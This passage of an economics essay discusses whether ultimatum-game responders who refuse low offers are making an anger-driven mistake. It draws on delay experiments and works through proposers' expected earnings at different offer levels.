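The effect of delay is probably the most useful of these results for deciding whether refusing is a mistake. A responder learns nothing new about the game by waiting ten minutes. The responder already knew that accepting would bring 2 coins and refusing none, and needs no calculation to compare them. If people change their answer after waiting, the most likely reason is that they are less angry. Other studies that Calvillo and Burgeno cite also found that anger is important in refusals.

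On this view, the responder wants to refuse at the time, but the wish fades. Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on whether we go by the responder's judgement when angry or when calm. A responder who regretted refusing ten minutes later, and would have paid to undo it, could fairly call it a mistake, but one who was less angry and still glad to have refused could not. The studies of delay measure what people choose after waiting, so they do not settle whether responders who refuse immediately later regret it.

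Responders seem to remain somewhat unwilling to accept low offers even after long reflection. Andreoni and Blanchard's responders had a whole day for each decision and still demanded about 20 per cent of the pie in the ordinary game. They had not yet seen an offer that could anger them, so anger in the moment is an unlikely explanation. This demand is low compared with other experiments, though, so calm responders may well accept offers that angry ones refuse.

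Proposers need to predict how the responder will feel when the answer is due, which in most experiments is immediately after the offer. A proposer is therefore right to expect an angry refusal of a low offer, even if the same responder would have accepted it ten minutes later.

Reflection would also have to make responders much more willing to accept offers of $3 or $2 before those offers earned proposers more than an equal split. In Calvillo and Burgeno's second study, responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 27 per cent of $2 offers, so proposers would have earned an average of $4.80, $4.74, $3.15 and $2.16 respectively. An offer of $4 would earn more than an equal split if responders accepted it just over 80 per cent of the time. An offer of $3 would need an acceptance rate of about 69 per cent, and $2 would need 60 per cent,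 more than twice the rate in the study.
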